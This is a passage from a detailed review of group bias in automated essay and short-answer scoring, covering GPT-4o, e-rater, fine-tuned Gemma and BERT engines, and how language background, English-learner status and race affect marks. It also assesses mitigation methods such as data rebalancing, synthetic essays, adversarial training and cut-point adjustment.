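The averages are consistent with this. Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above their overall average, and GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above its own. If GPT-4o treated all groups the same but raised its score by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from human raters, Asian American students would still lose 0.2 points more than average. Several other studies of chat models have found stronger compression than that.

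Compression explains the other groups' results less well. In a different sample of PERSUADE essays, Kwako and Ormerod found that Black students' human average was 0.30 points below White students'. If GPT-4o compressed scores evenly at every level of quality, Black students' average should therefore have fallen by about 0.1 points less than White students', but both fell by about 0.9. GPT-4o may have lowered scores most for the best essays, which would affect Asian American students most and the other groups nearly equally. Or it may have marked Black students slightly lower than White students whose essays were equally good. The averages are too rounded to show which explanation is right. It would help to compare GPT-4o's marks across groups for essays with the same human score, correcting for rater noise.

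Johnson and Zhang wrote that the extra penalty "doesn't seem fair" and was large enough to matter, but they didn't know its cause. Compression explains why a group of strong writers loses more, but their marks are still inaccurate, because students who should have received 6s didn't get them.

The Hechinger Report suggested that a few sample essays might reduce the problem. Burleigh and colleagues' audit included samples in its prompt, and GPT-4o's average score was close to the raters'. Examples may therefore correct overall harshness, though the two audits used different essays. GPT-4o still awarded no 6s, although the prompt stated that 0.61 percent of essays had earned one, which would be about 32 of the 5,200. Stating the percentage may even have contributed to this, because a model that scores one essay at a time and treats a 6 as very unlikely may choose a 5 every time, even though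 a few of the essays must be 6s.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models may treat these groups differently. The recent models in Popov's 2026 experiment changed their ratings only slightly, on average, when he changed the name in a document's filename. That experiment tested the effect of labels, so it doesn't show how those models score writing by students from different groups.

### Which differences repeat

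Gender differences are small with every kind of engine. ETS found no gender problem with e-rater, and the XLNet engine that Kwako and Ormerod tested favored girls by 0.06 standard deviations. Most of the nine engines in the 2024 comparison showed no significant CSD for gender on any question. The 2025 study of GPT-4o found almost no gender difference, and it cites earlier work by Yancey and others in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly by gender.

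Automated scoring tends to mark Black students slightly low. e-rater under-scored African American test-takers by 0.07 points on issue essays and about 0.2 on argument essays. XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations below White students with the same human scores, although rater noise could explain much of that. The agreement between two such different engines suggests the pattern may be real, but GPT-4o's similar losses for Black and White students are harder to interpret. The 2024 comparison can't help because it grouped all non-White students together, so a bonus for one group could hide a penalty for another.

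Some trained engines over-scored Asian students, while GPT-4o under-scored Asian Americans. e-rater gave Asian GRE test-takers slightly higher marks than human raters did, and gave those in mainland China much higher marks. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater also tended to over-score students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the TOEFL, and a BERT-based engine built for a 2021 competition over-scored Asian Americans on a reading test. Part of the reversal may come from comparing different people, since the writers in *PERSUADE* were American school students and many of those e-rater over-scored were adults writing in a foreign language. The results also don't divide neatly between old and new methods. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that a newer trained engine, a fine-tuned open model, gave lower marks to writers with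 East Asian first languages than to writers with European ones in the same proficiency band, though this could reflect real differences within the bands.

The evidence on economic status is the least settled. Among the nine engines, it was the characteristic most often linked to bias, but it is unclear which students the bias favored. DistilBERT treated richer and poorer students almost identically. Neither study would detect unfairness in the human scores themselves, and Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute about a quarter of the economic gap in human scores to writing style.

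These comparisons also mix different measures. A gap of 0.07 points between e-rater and human raters on all of a group's essays is a different quantity from a gap of 0.07 standard deviations among essays with the same human score. Gaps of this size could change rank, or even direction, if every study used the same measure.

### Small differences beside human disagreement

Two careful raters often disagree by far more than these group differences. In an ETS trial of new GRE questions, two raters' marks for the same issue essay correlated at 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The difference between the two marks therefore had a standard deviation of about

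0.93 × √(2 × (1 − 0.77)) = 0.63 points

That is nine times e-rater's average shortfall for African American test-takers on issue essays. Whether a single essay gets a strict or lenient rater affects the student's score much more than the engine's average bias for or against the student's group.

Averaged over a group of 1,000 essays, random disagreement of this size between raters shrinks to about 0.02 points, while a consistent shortfall of 0.07 points stays at 0.07. A testing program therefore can't dismiss a group difference just because its raters disagree with each other by a larger amount.

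### Near a pass mark

A small average difference matters most when a decision depends on a cutoff. Suppose a group's marks follow a bell curve and a scoring engine lowers all of them by 0.1 standard deviations, the usual limit for the standardized mean difference (SMD). How many more students in the group fail depends on where the pass mark is.

| Pass mark | Pass rate without the error | Pass rate with the error | Share of passes lost |
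|---|---|---|---|
| At the group's average | 50.0% | 46.0% | 8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 13.6% | 14% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.8% | 21% |

With an ordinary pass mark, 40 students in every thousand fail because of a scoring error that is within the audit limit. With a very selective pass mark, only about five in every thousand fail for this reason, but they are a fifth of those who should have passed. The harm is therefore easiest to overlook in scholarships and advanced classes, where few students from any group qualify. An engine's error can also be within the limit on average but well outside it near the cutoff, so a program that uses a pass mark should check errors near that mark.

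When essays get whole-number marks, a small average loss can fall entirely on a few students. An average loss of 0.1 points on a six-point scale can mean that nine students in ten get the right mark and the tenth loses a full point. If the essay is one part of a longer test, that point has less effect on the total score, but it can still move a student from just above a cutoff to below it.

The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the ETS experiment, where human raters gave 732 essays a 6 and GPT-4o gave three. If a school had offered a prize for every 6, the best writers in every group would have lost out under GPT-4o. Its marks also averaged 0.9 points lower than the raters', so a school that required a 3 to pass would have failed many students whom the raters had passed. Asian American students lost an extra quarter point, but most of the harm to those near the pass mark would have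 come from the loss that nearly all students shared.

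## Differences by first language and English-learner status

Suppose a student explains why two astronauts can't hear each other in space by writing "Sound no can go because is not air there." Taking off a point for the grammar is valid on an English test but biased on a physics test, because the physics is right. This is true even if the same engine marks both tests.

Language background is the hardest characteristic to audit for bias because its relevance depends on the test. Gender and race are irrelevant to what almost any test measures, but command of English is all that some tests measure, part of what a history essay measures, and mostly irrelevant to a short science answer.

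Schools stop classifying students as English learners once their English is good enough, and audits then usually count them with everyone else. The remaining English learners will therefore tend to have lower average scores, however well schools teach them. Rater noise and scoring engines' tendency to give scores near the middle both distort comparisons between groups with different averages, so an audit of English learners has to allow for both.

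### First languages on the TOEFL

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026), John Maurice Gayed tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, after fine-tuning it on 480 TOEFL essays that answered two questions. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. These essays answered eight other questions, such as whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

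The public collection gives each essay only a score band of low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma's band matched the human one for 77.8 percent of essays, and only two essays were off by two bands. Accuracy ranged from 76.8 to 80.5 percent across the eight questions, so training on just two topics did little harm. Accuracy also varied little by first language, from 75.6 percent for Italian speakers to 79.8 percent for Turkish speakers.

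The differences were much larger within bands. The last column of this table shows how many standard deviations Gemma's scores for each group were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Essays in high band | Accuracy, low band | Accuracy, medium band | Accuracy, high band | Offset within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
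| Hindi | 58.4% | 34.5% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 44.3% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 53.7% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 57.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 74.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |
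| Arabic | 18.1% | 59.5% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |

Gemma put almost half of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers in the medium band, but only one in seven of those by German speakers. It tended to rate low-band essays by German speakers too high, though there were only 15 of these. Speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones.

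Gayed found that the engine didn't favor languages that were common in its training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of these essays (56 and 52) but had opposite offsets, and Chinese speakers, who had written the most (83), scored below average. Gayed couldn't tell whether the differences arose because the engine reacts to features of a first language that shouldn't affect the mark, or because the European-language writers' essays were better than others in the same broad band.

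The table provides some evidence for real differences in quality. A group's offset closely follows its overall proficiency, with a correlation of 0.94 between the offset and the share of essays in the high band. Hindi speakers had about the same offset as French speakers, and Arabic speakers about the same as Chinese speakers, which would not be expected from a contrast between Europe and East Asia. Strong groups tend to have more essays near the top of each band, so an engine unaffected by first language would produce a similar pattern.

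Quality probably doesn't explain all of the 0.33-point gap between European-language and East Asian writers' medium-band essays. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve, the European-language writers' essays should average only about 0.1 points higher. Allowing for rater noise, with a reliability between 0.75 and 0.85, raises the expected gap to between 0.15 and 0.2 points. By this rough estimate, close to half of the actual gap could be bias.

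Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 over-scored German speakers the most of four language groups (SMD +0.29). This result is in the same direction as Gemma's, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to Gemma. But both studies used the same essays and bands, so the uncertainty about essay quality applies to both.

### French certification

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, found no comparable pattern in the Test de connaissance du français, an exam people take for purposes such as French citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight engines on 27,683 essays, each with a level from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). All eight used CamemBERT, a BERT-style model for French, and seven also used linguistic measurements such as error counts.

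The researchers found no bias by gender, writing task or language in overall score accuracy, overall score difference or the CSD. The engines also showed no bias on a separate set of 961 essays, each marked by at least nine raters. Averaging the scores of so many raters removes most of the noise that can hide or imitate bias.

The contrast with the TOEFL result has several possible causes. Each French engine was trained on about 22,000 essays instead of 480. The researchers had balanced the main collection by level and language, which would reduce distortions from differences in average skill. They also recorded the language each candidate used most in daily life, so a Korean speaker living in Paris might count as a French speaker.

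Small biases did appear among 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels. In the worst cases, language explained 20 percent of the variation in squared error, 15 percent of the variation in plain error, and another 11 percent once the human score was held fixed. Those figures are large by the standards of other audits, but they may be mostly chance. The researchers trained each engine ten times, testing it on a different tenth of the essays each time, which leaves about 79 of these essays per test. With eight language groups, chance alone would produce an average of

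7 / 78 = 0.09, or 9 percent,

and the largest of many such results would be higher. A human score is also a poor yardstick for an essay when the raters are two levels apart.

### Two writers the French audit missed

One candidate wrote to a friend about a burglary, spelling "mon sac" (my bag) as "mont sanc" and "carte d'identité" (identity card) as "cate d'idandite". Human raters placed the essay at B1, an intermediate level, because of its fluency and sentence structure. The engine gave it an A1, two levels lower. Another candidate described a wedding but typed "è" for nearly every "e". A French speaker can read the essay easily, and raters placed it at B1 or B2, but the engine also gave it an A1.

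Wilkens and colleagues attribute this to the engine's reliance on errors. Of the 48 linguistic measurements they selected, the error count correlated most strongly with the level human raters assigned (−0.79). They also classified the errors in 308 essays by hand. Among A1 and A2 essays, the engine tended to give higher levels to those with fewer misspelled or nonexistent words.

The person who wrote about the stolen bag should lose some credit, since spelling is part of knowing French. The person who wrote about the wedding may only have had a keyboard problem or, as the researchers suggest, an undiagnosed eye condition. The engine badly misjudges both people, but these errors need not affect the average for any language or gender, so an audit can correctly find no group-level bias.

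Each example is a single essay, so neither proves a stable bias against its writer. But the exam has three writing tasks, and someone with a faulty keyboard would probably type the same wrong letter in all of them. Averaging the three marks reduces random error but would not remove an error repeated in every task. France Éducation international, which runs the exam, uses its engine alongside human raters.

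### Too few English learners in the training data

Researchers often blame under-representation for bias against English learners. Training an engine means adjusting it to reduce its average error over all the example responses. If English learners wrote 15 percent of the examples, then

average error = 0.15 × (error for English learners) + 0.85 × (error for others).

Marking other students more accurately therefore lowers the total error much more than an equal improvement for English learners. High-scoring English learners affect the total least because there are so few of them. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the median question of California's state science test, only 3.76 percent of English learners' answers earned the top mark. A scoring engine could therefore learn to recognize excellent answers mainly from how fluent writers phrase them.

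Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested how the proportion of English learners in the training data affects automated scoring. They used eighth graders' answers to 21 questions from the same test, each scored from 0 to 2. For each question, they trained BERT separately on four equally sized sets of answers: English learners only, other students only, the natural mix (about 15 percent English learners), and equal numbers of both. They then compared the gap in average scores between English learners and other students under human scoring with the gap under automated scoring.

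| English learners' answers available per question | Human scores | Natural mix | Equal mix | English learners only | Other students only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| About 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| About 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

*Median gap in points.*

When 30,000 answers from English learners were available, the makeup of the training set hardly mattered. Even an engine trained without any English learners reproduced almost exactly the gap between English learners and other students in human scores. When only 200 were available, training on equal numbers of English learners and other students narrowed the gap by 0.12 points, and training on English learners alone nearly removed it.

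Engines trained only on English learners nearly closed the gap between English learners and other students, but this was not an improvement because their median accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 76 percent for engines trained on the natural mix. On at least one question the gap was exactly zero, as it would be if an engine gave everyone the same mark. The equal mix is more interesting because its accuracy also stayed at 76 percent, but Guo and colleagues couldn't tell whether it treated English learners more fairly or just gave other students lower marks.

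They conclude that automated scoring introduces no bias when the training data are large enough. Their evidence is weak for the middle size of training set. With only five questions of that size, their statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference, no matter how large the difference was. Their accuracy figures also cover all students together, so they don't show how accurately the engines marked English learners.

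Wang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found a small bias when they looked at top marks. For five questions with about 200,000 answers each, they trained BERT on roughly 1,400 of them, about 200 by English learners. This left thousands of English learners' answers for testing. On all five questions, BERT widened the gap between English learners' and other students' chances of a top mark, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap in average scores grew by at most 0.03 points.

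The fact that the gap widened is more informative than how much it widened. If an engine were equally likely to miss a top answer from either group, and equally likely to give a weaker answer from either group a top mark, its errors would narrow the gap. The widening therefore suggests that error rates differed between the groups. However, other students may have written more near misses, which are easier to mistake for top answers.

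Wang and colleagues also tested whether a scarcity of top-scoring answers by English learners was the cause, by adding 20 real ones to the training data. The widening shrank by about three-quarters, a half and a third on three of the questions, but hardly changed on the other two. So scarcity is probably part of the problem on some questions. It doesn't always lower marks, since the engine in the German PISA study over-scored students who spoke a foreign language at home.

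### Chat models and younger writers

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three prompted language models with the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning. American third and fourth graders wrote the 541 essays, which were about national parks or crabs. English learners made up 32 percent of the third graders and 46 percent of the fourth graders. Human raters scored each essay on six traits, for a total between 6 and 30.

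The researchers tried three prompts. The first contained the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. The second also told the model to act as a rater familiar with children of this age, and the third added five scored essays. Between the first prompt and the third, agreement with raters (QWK) rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for GPT-4o, from 0.30 to 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 0.43 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all below PEG's 0.76.

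The results by group come from the fullest prompt. A positive number in the fourth column means larger errors for English learners, whether their marks were too high or too low. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Engine | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students | Difference in size of error (points) | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | +0.69* | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 0.010* |
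| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.016* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.009* |

Every engine's agreement with raters, measured by QWK, was lower on English learners' essays. But the chat models' errors were slightly, though not significantly, smaller for English learners, so the lower QWK doesn't mean these models' marks were less accurate. QWK depends on the spread of scores as well as the size of errors, so the same errors would produce a lower QWK if English learners' scores were closer together.

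PEG's errors were about 0.7 points larger for English learners, on a scale with a 24-point range. Its conditional score difference (CSD) wasn't significant, so the most likely reason is that PEG was less accurate on weaker essays, and English learners wrote more of them.

Huang and Wilson interpret the chat models' significant CSDs as a subtler unfairness that remains among students of equal proficiency. But they measured the size of errors and not their direction, and their CSD appears to do the same. The CSDs show that errors differed slightly between comparable students, with English-learner status explaining at most 1.6 percent of the variation, but not which group had the larger errors. Schools need to know whether English learners lost marks, which a version that kept the sign of each error would show.

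### When weak language passes for weak understanding

None of these studies of English learners tests whether an engine underrates students' knowledge because they express it poorly. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) comes much closer. It uses 116 answers by ninth graders in Hamburg to the question of why one astronaut can hear another only when their helmets touch. An expert scored the physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

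Eleven engines then scored the answers for physics. In nine of them, a language model converted each answer into numbers, and a statistical classifier trained on the expert's scores used those numbers to assign a mark. The other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, prompted with the scoring guide. Among answers with the same physics score, every engine was more likely to under-score those with weaker language. Each one-point drop on the language scale multiplied the odds of a mark being too low rather than correct by 1.3 to 3.9. For example, an engine that under-scored 10 percent of answers at one language level and marked the rest correctly would under-score 13 to 30 percent at the level below.

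The association was statistically significant for only five of the eleven engines, and all eleven marked the same 116 answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven separate studies would be. Some engines under-scored very few answers (seven, in one case), which makes the estimates imprecise. Word choice can also reflect how well a student understands the physics. "The noise has nothing to go through" is less precise than "sound needs a medium", and a marker might reasonably doubt that the writer fully understands the idea. Feser and Tschisgale measured how well students wrote, whatever their first language, so the result applies equally to native speakers who write poorly.

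Spelling seems to matter less. Feser and Tschisgale cite several studies, including *The Impact of Misspelled Words on Automated Computer Scoring* (2016), as evidence that spelling mistakes and minor grammatical errors have little systematic effect on trained engines' content scores. An engine that matches whole words may still miss a misspelled technical term unless the same misspelling appeared in its training data. Speakers of the same language often share misspellings, and those of small language groups may be rare in the training data, so these groups could be affected most.

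The physics result and the earlier experiment, in which chat models took marks off essays for non-native phrasing, together suggest that sentence structure and word choice are more likely than spelling to bias content scores. Feser and Tschisgale recommend checking this by varying an answer's language while keeping its physics the same, but they didn't run that experiment.

### Memorized phrases

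Some test-takers prepare for English exams by memorizing templates. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes these as fixed texts with gaps that the test-taker fills in to suit the question. A typical template contains advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors, and a scoring engine may reward all of these. Templates are more practical than whole memorized essays when a test draws on a large pool of questions.

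Engines may reward template text more than human raters do, because a rater who has read the same opening many times will recognize it. If coaching is common in one country, its test-takers could gain as a group, as ETS researchers suspected of GRE test-takers in mainland China. Gemma scored Chinese speakers' TOEFL essays slightly low for their band, so any advantage from templates doesn't apply to every engine and test.

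Among these studies, only Walsh and Ivan ran a direct experiment, in which a stock phrase raised scores by a small amount (0.16 standard deviations). They tested one phrase, didn't have people score the altered answers, and didn't compare language groups. A fair comparison would need templated and original essays by speakers of the same language, because an average for all Chinese speakers combines people who memorized a template with people who wrote every sentence themselves, and an engine may over-score the first group and under-score the second.

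## Ways to reduce bias and what they cost

Developers can try to reduce bias before training an engine, during training or after the engine has produced marks. Published results need careful reading because a remedy can bring every group's SMD closer to zero by making the engine stricter or more lenient with everyone. This corrects marks that were too high or too low overall but doesn't change the differences between groups.

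### Reviewing features and rebalancing the data

Experts can review the features that a feature-based engine measures and remove any that reflect a student's background more than the skill being tested. Loukina and colleagues used statistics to choose which features to remove from their speech engine, which lowered the conditional score difference (CSD) but worsened accuracy and the overall score difference. Experts can't do this kind of review with a fine-tuned model because it has no list of features.

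Rebalancing changes which essays the engine learns from, or how much each one counts. In the study of California science answers, the mix mattered mainly when data were scarce. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, tried weighting on 30,778 essays from ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE. Among essays with high human scores, their fine-tuned engine under-scored second-language writers relative to native speakers by 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a six-point scale. Counting each second-language essay about 6.5 times as heavily did not reduce accuracy, but it only narrowed the gap to 0.094. Weighting increases the influence of the same few essays but adds no new ones.

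### Generating extra essays

Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (ETS Research Memorandum RM-26-06), tested whether language models could supply the missing essays. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five PERSUADE essays at a time, all by students of one racial group and with the same score. They asked the model to guess the group, then write new essays in that style that would earn a given score. GPT-4 produced about 5,000 usable essays and GPT-4o about 5,500.

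Each model guessed the right group for about a third of its essays. Whatever the examples were, GPT-4 guessed Asian most often and GPT-4o guessed White most often. The examples had some influence, because the success rates for the five groups averaged a little over 30 percent, and they would have averaged 20 percent if the examples had had no effect.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on 10,875 real essays, either alone or with generated essays for every group except White students, and tested it on 2,000 other essays.

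| Training essays | QWK | Asian SMD | Black SMD | Hispanic SMD | Other SMD | White SMD | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.826 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, right guess | 0.826 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, wrong guess | 0.829 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, right guess | 0.825 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
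| Plus GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.833 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The original engine scored every group too high by about the same amount, and adding the generated essays mostly removed that shared error, even for White students, who had no essays added. The differences between groups stayed the same or grew, although Badola and colleagues conclude that the generated essays can help to mitigate bias. Some of that growth may be chance, since the test set had only 98 Asian writers, few enough for chance to shift their SMD by about 0.06.

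Overall accuracy hardly changed. Essays with a wrong guess worked at least as well as those with a right one, though there were more than twice as many essays with a wrong guess. Nobody checked that the generated essays deserved their assigned scores. The generated essays were shorter than the real ones but had higher scores on average, so an engine trained on them might rely less on length. That could help concise writers, but the study didn't test it.

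### Bias amplification

Wang and colleagues' method, called BRIDGE, also generates extra training examples, but it targets a narrower problem. They define bias amplification as a gap between groups in an engine's predictions that exceeds the gap in the human scores. For top marks on a science question,

amplification = (O − E) in the engine's marks − (O − E) in the human marks

where E is the share of English learners who get the top mark and O is the share of other students who do. If humans give it to 20 percent of other students and 5 percent of English learners, and the engine gives it to 20.4 and 4.4 percent, the gap grows from 15 points to 16 and the amplification is 1 percentage point.

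Two kinds of error can cause this: undeserved top marks for other students and missed top answers by English learners. Wang and colleagues trace both to the scarcity of excellent answers by English learners, so BRIDGE tries to supply some:

1. Take a top-scoring answer by a student who is not an English learner, and any answer by an English learner.
2. Ask GPT-4o to express the scientific content of the first in the language patterns of the second.
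3. Train another model to tell real answers from generated ones, and keep only those it rates as more than 60 percent likely to be real.
4. Label these as top-scoring answers by English learners, add 20 to the training data and train the engine as usual.

The training procedure doesn't change. The researchers compared BRIDGE with adding 20 real answers, 20 duplicates or 20 paraphrases of existing ones, and averaged the results of ten training runs for each. The table gives the amplification in percentage points.

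| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE reduced bias about as well as real answers did, or better, and accuracy never changed by more than about 0.2 percentage points. None of the methods, including BRIDGE, helped on question 4. The filter in step 3 mattered most on question 3, where the amplification was still 0.71 when BRIDGE was used without it.

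The improvement is clearest on questions 1 and 5, but even there a school couldn't count on it. Repeating the training from a different random start typically changed the result by almost 0.9 points, about as much as BRIDGE did on average. Total amplification also falls if an engine starts giving English learners undeserved top marks, and Wang and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately.

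The method assumes that content and language can be separated. That assumption is reasonable for a short science answer, but the researchers acknowledge that it may fail when the test also measures expression.

### Changing the training procedure

Adversarial training pairs the engine with a second network that predicts each writer's group from the engine's hidden state. The engine learns to score well while making those predictions less accurate. In Fan and Yun's study, this cut the gap for strong second-language writers from 0.103 to 0.071, but agreement with human scores (QWK) fell from 0.728 to 0.701.

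The researchers' own method, contrastive training, compares each essay with two others: one by a writer from the other language group with almost the same human score, and one with a clearly different score. Training made the engine's representations of the matched pair more similar and the third essay's more distinct from them. The gap fell to 0.062 and agreement rose to 0.756, but marks fell for everyone, by the equivalent of 0.15 points on a six-point scale.

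Fan and Yun rescaled scores from two collections with different rubrics, so essays with the same rescaled score weren't necessarily equally good. That mismatch could explain some of the original gap and some of the improvement.

Adversarial training can also fail to reduce bias. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it on models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Bias hardly changed, except in one model that lost most of its bias and much of its accuracy. Even before adversarial training, the second network could find little information about group in the models, so the bias probably came from somewhere else, such as the data.

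### Limiting reliance on length

Besides comparing essays by content, as Jeon and Strube did, developers can estimate how length affects marks and remove that effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a chatbot ranking in which a language model chooses the better of two replies. They fitted a regression that predicts the choice from the difference in length and other factors, then used it to predict the choice if the lengths were equal. The ranking's correlation with one based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

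In the earlier example of two equally good essays of 240 and 400 words, an engine that treated both as 320 words long would give each a score of 3.78, instead of 3.46 for the shorter and 4.10 for the longer.

If length reflects how fully an essay develops its ideas in ways the quality measure misses, removing the effect of length makes the marks less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of the reward models that score chatbots' replies, reports that earlier methods often overcorrected and hurt performance. Its own aim is for equally correct answers to score the same whatever their length. For essays, that would mean giving equally complete arguments the same score, and someone would first have to identify which arguments are equally complete. None of these studies measured whether concise students' marks became fairer.

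### Labeling arguments and errors

A scoring engine might need fewer shortcuts if its input included labels for an essay's structure. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025) added labels to PERSUADE essays before scoring them. One model marked seven parts of an argument, such as claims, evidence and rebuttals, and other software marked errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Ormerod then fine-tuned a model to score the labeled text.

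In Ormerod's study, argument labels raised average agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, from 0.860 to 0.868. Error labels alone lowered it to 0.858, and both together gave 0.866. The error-finding software caught fewer mistakes than Ormerod expected, which may be why its labels didn't help. The study also reports standardized mean differences.

| Group | Text only | Argument labels | Error labels | Both |
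|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Hispanic | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Black | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | −0.43 | −0.41 | −0.44 | −0.21 |
| Two or more races | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| English learner | −0.59 | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.54 |
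| Economically disadvantaged | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Disability | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.49 | −0.42 |

These figures may show ordinary differences between students' scores rather than the engine's errors. If they are errors, they are several times the usual limit of 0.10. In the text-only column, White students are 0.26 above Black students, almost exactly the gap between the two groups in human scores on this collection. The figures for girls and poorer students are also close to the differences between those groups' human averages and the overall average. Errors this large would be surprising in such an accurate engine, and Badola and colleagues' engine, trained on essays from the same collection, showed no errors close to this size.

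Ormerod cautiously suggests that using both kinds of label reduces some biases, but most of the change looks like a general rise in marks, which moves negative SMDs closer to zero and positive ones further away. The engine's overall SMD rose from −0.023 to 0.021. Adding that difference of about 0.04 to the text-only column gives −0.55 for English learners, −0.32 for poorer students and 0.48 for Asian students, which are close to the figures in the last column.

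### Adjusting the marks afterwards

The simplest correction after training is to subtract the engine's average error from its scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating that error from a small set of human-scored essays, but they didn't test this. The correction should fix general harshness, but not gaps between groups.

Ormerod proposes adjusting the cut points, the boundaries between marks, as a next step. An engine would normally round a score of 3.46 to 3, but a developer can lower the boundary between 3 and 4 from 3.5 to 3.4. Moving several boundaries can also spread out marks that cluster in the middle.

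Rangel and Davalos tested this with cut points learned from 100 human-scored essays. Before the adjustment, their best model gave a 5 or 6 to 9 percent of the essays that raters had scored that high. Afterwards, it did so for 53 percent. But stretching the scale also enlarged the model's random errors, so the share of essays with errors of two points or more rose from 7 percent to 20 percent, and QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538.

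Their formula that combines three models' marks with essay length solved that problem. It found 71 percent of the best essays and made large errors on only 3 percent of all essays, but it disadvantages strong writers who are brief. The length formula can also fail on a new topic. When the researchers predicted scores from length alone, using cut points learned on six other topics, agreement was only 0.49 on the topic with the longest essays.

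### Sending doubtful answers to people

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose having the engine mark answers that seem fully right or fully wrong and having people mark the partly correct ones. They haven't tested this approach, which depends on the engine correctly identifying partly correct answers.

The alternative is to route responses by confidence, as Texas does. Chat models can state how confident they are. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), a study for the education nonprofit Khan Academy, tested this on 2,100 decisions about students' mathematical explanations. Given one correct and one incorrect decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 had stated higher confidence in the correct one about 86 percent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figure was 68 percent, because it reported near-certainty for nearly every decision.

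Burleigh sent doubtful cases to a larger model instead of a person. With the Claude models, this came close to the larger model's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost. Burleigh also found that the models were less confident where human experts had disagreed, so a single human marker may not settle the hardest cases.

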